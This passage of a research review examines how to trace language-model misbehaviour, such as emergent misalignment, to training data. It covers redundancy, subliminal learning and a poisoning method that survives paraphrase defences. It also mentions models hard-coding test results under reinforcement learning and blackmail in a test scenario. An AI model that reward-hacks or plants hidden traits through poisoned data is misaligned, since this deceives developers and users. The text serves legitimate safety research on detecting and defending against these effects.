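| Changing these examples changes the behaviour | Retraining without them has more effect than retraining without random examples |
| The behaviour would not have appeared without them | Retraining without any of them returns the behaviour to its level before fine-tuning |
| A certain property of the examples was responsible | Retraining on versions that differ only in that property changes the behaviour |
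| A certain mechanism inside the model produced the behaviour | Changing the data changes that part of the model, and changing that part changes the behaviour |

The retraining test establishes only that changing the 300 examples as a group changes the behaviour, not whether any single example had an effect. The evidence on the other claims comes mostly from text models, with some from image generators and a classifier of handwritten digits, and none from vision-language models.

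### Fifty harmful examples out of 300

Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its training set holds at least 50 harmful examples, and the set holds 300.

| Harmful examples removed | Harmful examples left | Does the model misbehave? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | yes |
| 150 | 150 | yes |
| 250 | 50 | yes |
| 251 | 49 | no |
| 300 | 0 | no |

Suppose a training set contains 300 harmful examples, and any 50 of them are enough to cause the misbehaviour. No group of 250 or fewer is necessary, because at least 50 would remain, but the 300 together are necessary. A retraining test that removed the 150 top-ranked examples would therefore show no effect, even if all 150 were harmful.

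Suppose a model misbehaves only if its training data contains at least 50 harmful examples, and the data contains 300. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, can divide the credit for the misbehaviour among them. It adds the examples in random order and credits the one that triggers the misbehaviour, which is the 50th harmful example. Each of the 300 is equally likely to come 50th, so each receives 1/300 of the credit. This division is fair, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing an example.

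A smoother version of the threshold shows what an influence score would pick up. Let the rate of misbehaviour with n harmful examples be

rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(n − 50)/5)).

With n = 50 harmful examples, one more raises the rate of misbehaviour by about 5 percentage points. At n = 300, the rate is so close to 100% that another example makes no measurable difference. The log-odds of misbehaviour, however, are (n − 50)/5, so each example raises them by 0.2 at any n. If φ behaves like the log-odds, an investigator would give all 300 examples the same positive score. Those scores would be correct for φ, but removing any one example would not measurably change the behaviour.

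The bad-advice data of Paulo and colleagues was partly redundant, since removing a random fifth changed almost nothing and a random twentieth was enough to misalign the model. To show that a group of examples was necessary, an investigator has to remove the whole group and find that the behaviour returns to its original level. The investigator can then train on increasing numbers of the suspected examples to find how many are needed to produce the behaviour.

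### Attribution decay in image generators

The largest direct measurement of this kind of redundancy is of image-generating models. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) measured how much a generated image would change if one image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist had been missing from the training data.

Training a new model without each unit of training data would have taken too much compute, so Dai and Gifford built models from which they could remove a unit after training. Each model is an ensemble of diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise from it step by step. The components train separately on different parts of the data, and the ensemble averages their predictions at each step. To remove a unit, they drop every component that trained on it.

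Units are assigned to components so that removing one unit removes no others. With four components, each unit can go to a different pair, which allows six units. Dropping components 1 and 2 removes the unit that went to that pair. Every other unit went to at least one of components 3 and 4, so the remaining ensemble was still trained on it. The number of possible units grows quickly with the number of components. Twenty components, with each unit in ten of them, could cover 184,756 units.

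Dai and Gifford generated a picture with the full ensemble, then regenerated it without each unit in turn, using the same starting noise and prompt. They call the largest change from any removal the counterfactual radius. Across 24 ensembles trained on 256 to 162,770 images, the average radius shrank roughly as a power law as the training set grew, which they named attribution decay. This decay occurred for single images, people and artists. In a model trained on 1,336 artworks, one generated picture most resembled a painting attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and omitting all of Campin's work changed the generated picture significantly. In a model trained on 50,000 artworks, another generated picture most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones, but omitting all of Jones's work left the generated picture largely unchanged.

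The radius could fall as a dataset grows simply because each image is a smaller share of the data. To control for this, Dai and Gifford divided a set of handwritten digits into 96 units, so that removing one unit always removed about 1% of the data. The radius still fell as the training set grew from 256 to 8,192 images.

The ensemble is a more serious worry because averaging its components may dampen the influence of any one image, so an ordinary model might depend more on single images. Dai and Gifford checked this by retraining 1,280 ordinary models, each with one image left out, on sets of 256 and 1,024 digit images. They found the same decline, though only at this small scale.

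An "unattributable" picture usually still changes slightly when a unit is missing. Of 3,731 generated digits in pure black and white, only 14 stayed exactly the same whichever unit was missing. Large generators also reproduce a training image almost exactly at a rate of around one in a million.

Dai and Gifford did not test models that output text. They conjecture that the decay occurs because a large dataset contains the same features many times. Since this repetition is a property of the data, they expect the decay in other kinds of model too. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Dai told Yavuz (2026) that a generator could produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* even if the original were not in the training data, as long as the data contained traces of it.

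The conjecture fits what Grosse and colleagues found in pretrained text models, where no single passage had a large effect on the answers they examined. It is less relevant to a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples from one narrow source, because the investigator can treat the whole source as the unit of attribution. Dai and Gifford say their results do not rule out attribution to larger groups. An obscure fact that appears in only two documents may also remain attributable, however large the corpus is. Attribution to a single document is most likely to fail for a behaviour that very many documents support, such as a general manner of answering.

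### Examples that matter only together

Redundant examples have less effect individually than as a group. Conversely, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes examples that have no effect until someone adds harmless data to them.

In one experiment, researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, it never answered in German. They then added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written without the instruction, for users with other names or none. The resulting model answered in German for 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps still produced no German, so longer training does not explain the difference.

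To explain this, Clarke and colleagues propose a regression in which the model can associate German with the task or with the name. In a small version, the predicted strength of the trait is 3a when only the number task is present, b when only the name Michael is present, and 3a + b when both are. The factor of 3 represents the assumption that the task is a stronger feature of the prompt than the name. Training on Michael's lists alone requires 3a + b = 1. Many pairs of values satisfy this, and regularisation, which favours small weights, gives a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The trait then has a strength of only 0.1 when someone mentions Michael in an ordinary question. Adding the clean lists also requires 3a = 0, which forces b = 1, so the name alone brings out the trait in full.

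Removal effects measure what would happen without certain data, but they are not shares of blame. Removing either Michael's 5,000 lists or the 100,000 clean ones would eliminate the German answers. Each removal would therefore have an effect of 72 percentage points, and the two effects add up to 144. In the case with 300 harmful examples, the effects of removing them one at a time added up to zero.

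Necessity can also depend on the model and the amount of data. In one run, Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4b-it on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, and the model answered in German to 74.0% of prompts containing the name. A suspicious batch that looks harmless when an auditor tests it alone may therefore become harmful in the full training mixture. Similarly, an example's influence score in one dataset may not hold in another.

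### From a list of examples to a property

Once a group of examples has passed the test, the investigator usually reads them to find what they have in common. Advocates of influence functions hope this will explain failures. If a model gives a revisionist account of a massacre, the traced documents might show whether it learned the account from state propaganda, copied euphemisms from news reports, or made something up because its training data contained too little on the subject.

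Paulo and colleagues produced rankings that worked for bad advice, but they concede that their method "does not shed light on why these particular examples are more influential" and that they have no convincing hypothesis about which characteristic of the data matters. It is reasonable to hope that reading the top-ranked examples will be more informative for facts and propaganda, where a document's content may be recognisable in the answer. Even there, reading can only suggest which property matters. If the top-ranked examples are overconfident, they may also be blunter, shorter or more often about money, so removing them would not show which of these properties was responsible.

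To test whether a property of the training data causes misbehaviour, an investigator has to change that property and leave the rest alone. The control in Betley and colleagues' insecure-code experiments did this by presenting the code as educational material. This largely prevented emergent misalignment, so the vulnerabilities are not sufficient by themselves to cause it. The control changed the implied relationship between the assistant and the user, who receives what they asked for instead of a hidden flaw.

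Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) turned the same idea into a technique called inoculation prompting. They kept the unwanted answers in the training data but changed the prompts to ask for them, for instance by telling the model to hard-code a solution to pass the tests. In four settings, the fine-tuned models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the useful skills. Someone who read only the answers would find no difference between the two training sets. An influence score can reflect the difference, because the gradient of an answer depends on the prompt before it, but the score does not show that the prompt is the reason.

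Such controls should also be tested with prompts like those used in training, because the misbehaviour may remain under those prompts. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples in which the assistant games the stated criterion for success, under a system prompt that asks it only to satisfy the grading script. Tested with that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, about as often as before training. They then trained on a mixture of 20% these examples and 80% ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt. The rate of misaligned answers rose to 15.7% under the grading-script prompt but stayed about the same under the ordinary prompt, so an evaluation using only ordinary prompts would have missed the change.

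Investigators can also build the training data so that its properties vary independently. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned each text model on misaligned answers from one of the twelve combinations and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. It also spread readily between advice and tutoring, possibly because both let the model tell the user what to do.

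Part of this pattern could arise because some prompts give the model more opportunity to misbehave. A request to summarise a passage about mathematics leaves little room for an answer that is harmful but still coherent, and Askin and colleagues found higher rates of misalignment on prompts that an LLM judge rated as leaving more room. They also found that task had a stronger effect than subject in an artificial language, where they could set the similarity of tasks and subjects directly. In that experiment, "misaligned" meant only that the model gave the second of two permitted answers, so the result supports the claim about transfer without involving anything harmful.

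The faces data would allow a similar control. An investigator could keep every photograph and stereotyping answer but rewrite the question so that the user asks for examples of prejudice for a course on discrimination. If the broad misbehaviour disappeared, the stereotypes in the answers would not be enough to cause it. If it remained, the investigator would have to look for the cause in the answers or the photographs.

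### Traits that no example shows

Reading the training data does not always reveal the cause of a behaviour. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from data with no apparent connection to the trait. For example, a student trained on lists of numbers generated by a teacher that prefers owls comes to prefer owls too. Cloud and colleagues therefore warn in *Subliminal Learning* that filtering bad behaviour out of the data might be insufficient.

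*Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* points out that a student's answers about favourite animals or trees can shift after fine-tuning on any data. Experimenters may also be tempted to report only the traits that transferred. The proper comparison is with a student trained on lists from a teacher without the trait.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) explains the effect as an accumulation of small shifts. The teacher's outputs favour the trait slightly on average, although individual examples vary. Suppose that 10,000 lists shift the log-odds of answering "owl" by an average of 0.0005 each, with a standard deviation of 0.005. About 46% of the lists then lower the odds, but the total shift is about 5, which multiplies the odds by roughly 150. No single list could be identified as the cause, because the effect comes from the small average shift across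 the whole collection.

If the effects of training examples vary this much, an investigator should be able to select examples that together favour a behaviour, even when the full set does not. Long and Paulo (2026) did this without a teacher model in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*. They trained a model to continue lists with uniformly random numbers, then estimated how much training on each number made the model more likely to name a certain animal as its favourite. They then trained a new model from the same starting point on the same lists, but left selected numbers out of the loss, which changed the animal the model named.

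The influence scores in this preliminary experiment passed a retraining test, so changing those numbers in the training data does change the behaviour. But probably no general property of the numbers explains this, because the ones that worked best differed between models, and even between seeds and data orders for the same model. A number that favours elephants in one run may not do so in the next. Long and Paulo say they are unsure why the method works.

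Ordinary subliminal learning becomes much weaker when teacher and student are different models. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a related data-poisoning method that works whichever model writes the data and whichever model trains on it. The method also survived 11 data-level defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. This suggests that the signal is at least partly in the meaning of the answers, since paraphrasing would destroy most patterns in the exact choice of words.

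*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) used the poisoned and clean versions of these datasets to test attribution methods. Its unsupervised gradient-based method, GradDiff, could identify the poisoned trait without the investigator specifying which trait to look for. This is an advance over ranking examples for a behaviour the investigator already knows about. But identifying what a dataset teaches does not by itself show which examples teach it or why. A developer with an ordinary dataset would also usually lack a clean version to compare it with.

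*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) introduces another unsupervised method, STIFLE, which identified a trait that a teacher model had passed on subliminally. The method assumes that the teacher expresses the trait consistently across tasks, and the paper reports tests on only one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

Something similar seems to happen in real post-training. In *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, Engels and Nanda removed two traits from a Gemini model, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario, by replacing answers, but not by dropping prompts. They attribute both traits largely to the teacher model that wrote the answers, but still do not know which datapoints carry them. If nearly every answer from that teacher carries a little of the trait, dropping a few leaves many others that still teach it, whereas answers from a different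 teacher counteract it. The cause may then be better described as "answers from this teacher" than as any list of examples.

Askin and colleagues separated the teacher's effect from that of the data more directly. They kept the same misaligned teacher and changed the text on which it supervised the student, sometimes using maths problems or another model's answers. The text affected how much misalignment the student acquired, and the teacher determined which subjects and tasks the misalignment affected most.

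### What happens inside the model

An explanation of how training data causes misbehaviour has to describe the model as well as the data. The leading proposal for emergent misalignment is that the bad examples strengthen a persona the model already had. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of writer and character, some of them malicious. When the model is then fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice, strengthening one of these characters may be an easier way to predict the answers than learning a narrow new habit.

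Paulo and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Wang and colleagues that support this account. Strengthening "evil" persona features in a model's activations raised its misalignment, and weakening them lowered it but did not eliminate it. The features therefore account for part of the misalignment, and something else may account for the rest. The finding that persona directions form early in pretraining and still work in the finished model also fits this account.

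If this explanation is right, the misbehaviour has causes in both pretraining and fine-tuning. The model would not have become misaligned without the bad advice in the fine-tuning set, but that advice might have taught it only to give bad advice if pretraining text had not already taught it to imitate malicious characters. A ranking of the fine-tuning set covers the bad advice but leaves out the pretraining text.

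Subliminal learning may work in a similar way. A system prompt that gives the teacher a trait often acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and a student trained on the teacher's outputs learns approximately that vector. Traits do not seem to transfer when no fixed vector approximates the prompt's effect well.

These experiments change the activations and observe the behaviour, but a complete account also has to connect the activations to the training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* does this for attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between positions in a text. It uses influence functions to find the pretraining samples that contributed most to certain heads in the Pythia family of text models. Removing a small fraction of these samples significantly hindered the heads' formation, and adding more of them sped it up. Random changes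 to the data had neither effect.

Some of these were induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Researchers have long suspected that they underlie in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* presents its results as direct causal evidence for this link. The evidence concerns two abilities that are not forms of misbehaviour. It is good but not conclusive, because the removed text might also have taught in-context learning in another way.

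The same approach could test the persona account. An investigator would use the strength of the malicious persona as φ, as Concept Influence does, then remove the top-ranked examples and retrain. If the persona account is right, the persona feature and the misbehaviour should both weaken. Adding the feature back to the retrained model's activations should then restore the misbehaviour. If it did not, the examples must also have contributed to the misbehaviour through some other part of the model.

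### Regions of the pretraining corpus

Redundancy and noise both make it hard to trace a behaviour to pretraining data. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret, so they combined the scores by region. They divided the pretraining corpus of OLMo3-7B into 576 regions, each pairing one of 24 topics, such as literature, with one of 24 formats. They then asked which regions supported the model's reasoning about social situations and which supported its reasoning about science and mathematics.

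The study used 5.68 million documents, according to HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), an interactive version of the results. That is an average of nearly 10,000 per region. If the errors in the scores were independent, the error in an average over 10,000 documents would be 100 times smaller than the error in a single score. Averaging does not reduce an error that affects a whole region, such as a bias towards short texts in a region made up of short texts.

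Matlin and colleagues checked the map by unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget selected text. When the model forgot high-scoring topics, its performance on the matching test fell more than when it forgot random text from the same topics. Forgetting literature, for example, made it worse at SocialIQA, a set of questions about people's motives and reactions. According to a summary from MATS, a research training programme, the selective effect also appeared in two other models with open training data. However, the map of influential regions differed between corpora.

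They call this "partial causal validation", which seems fair. Unlearning shows that the finished model's ability overlaps with what it learned from those texts, but not that a model trained without them would have lacked the ability. Such a model might have learned the same thing from film reviews or advice columns, and ruling that out would take a new pretraining run. Unlearning is still the most practical method available for a corpus of this size, and Matlin and colleagues have extended it to moral judgement and social bias, which are closer to misbehaviour.

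Even accurate attribution may identify text that never mentions the behaviour. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2025) traced facts in an 8-billion-parameter model. Many influential passages stated the fact, but others only strengthened the model's expectations about common names or the type of relation. The passages that stated a fact were often not the ones that most influenced the answer, though the two overlapped more as models became larger and trained on more text. By analogy, a prejudiced answer could come partly from text that expresses no prejudice but strengthens the model's association between a certain group and a certain occupation.

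### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, a reward function scores the answer, and training makes highly scored answers more likely. The model therefore generates the text it is trained on during training. If an investigator removes one answer from an early step, the model changes slightly and generates different answers at every later step. The influence formulas so far hold the rest of the data fixed, so they capture the answer's direct effect but not its effect on later training data.

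Suppose a model cheats on 1% of programming tasks by hard-coding the expected results, and the reward function does not detect this. Each round of training multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.5.

| Rounds of training | Cheating rate | Rate if the first round had rewarded no cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 28% |
| 20 | 97% | 96% |

Removing the first round's cheating only delays the process by a round, which changes the cheating rate by 9 percentage points after ten rounds and by about 1 after twenty. A reward function that never rewarded cheating would have left the rate at 1%. The most useful cause to report is therefore the flaw in the reward function, which is not an example in any dataset. An attribution method for reinforcement learning would have to score prompts and parts of the reward function as well as answers, and follow their effects through the data from later rounds.

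The closest experimental evidence comes from on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates its own answers and a teacher model scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to generate it. Askin and colleagues found that a misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment this way, even though the student never trained on text the teacher had generated. The transfer was stronger than in ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. As with the flawed reward function, the problem came from the scoring, so searching the student's text for harmful passages could have missed it.

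Habits from reinforcement learning can also reach models that never went through it. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, started from a version of Qwen3.5-9B that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes rationalised its choices. Student models trained on its reasoning and answers learned to rationalise breaking a rule. This could happen even when either choice was allowed in every dilemma in their training data. To trace such a habit to its origin, an investigator would need the record of the teacher's training as well as the student's data.
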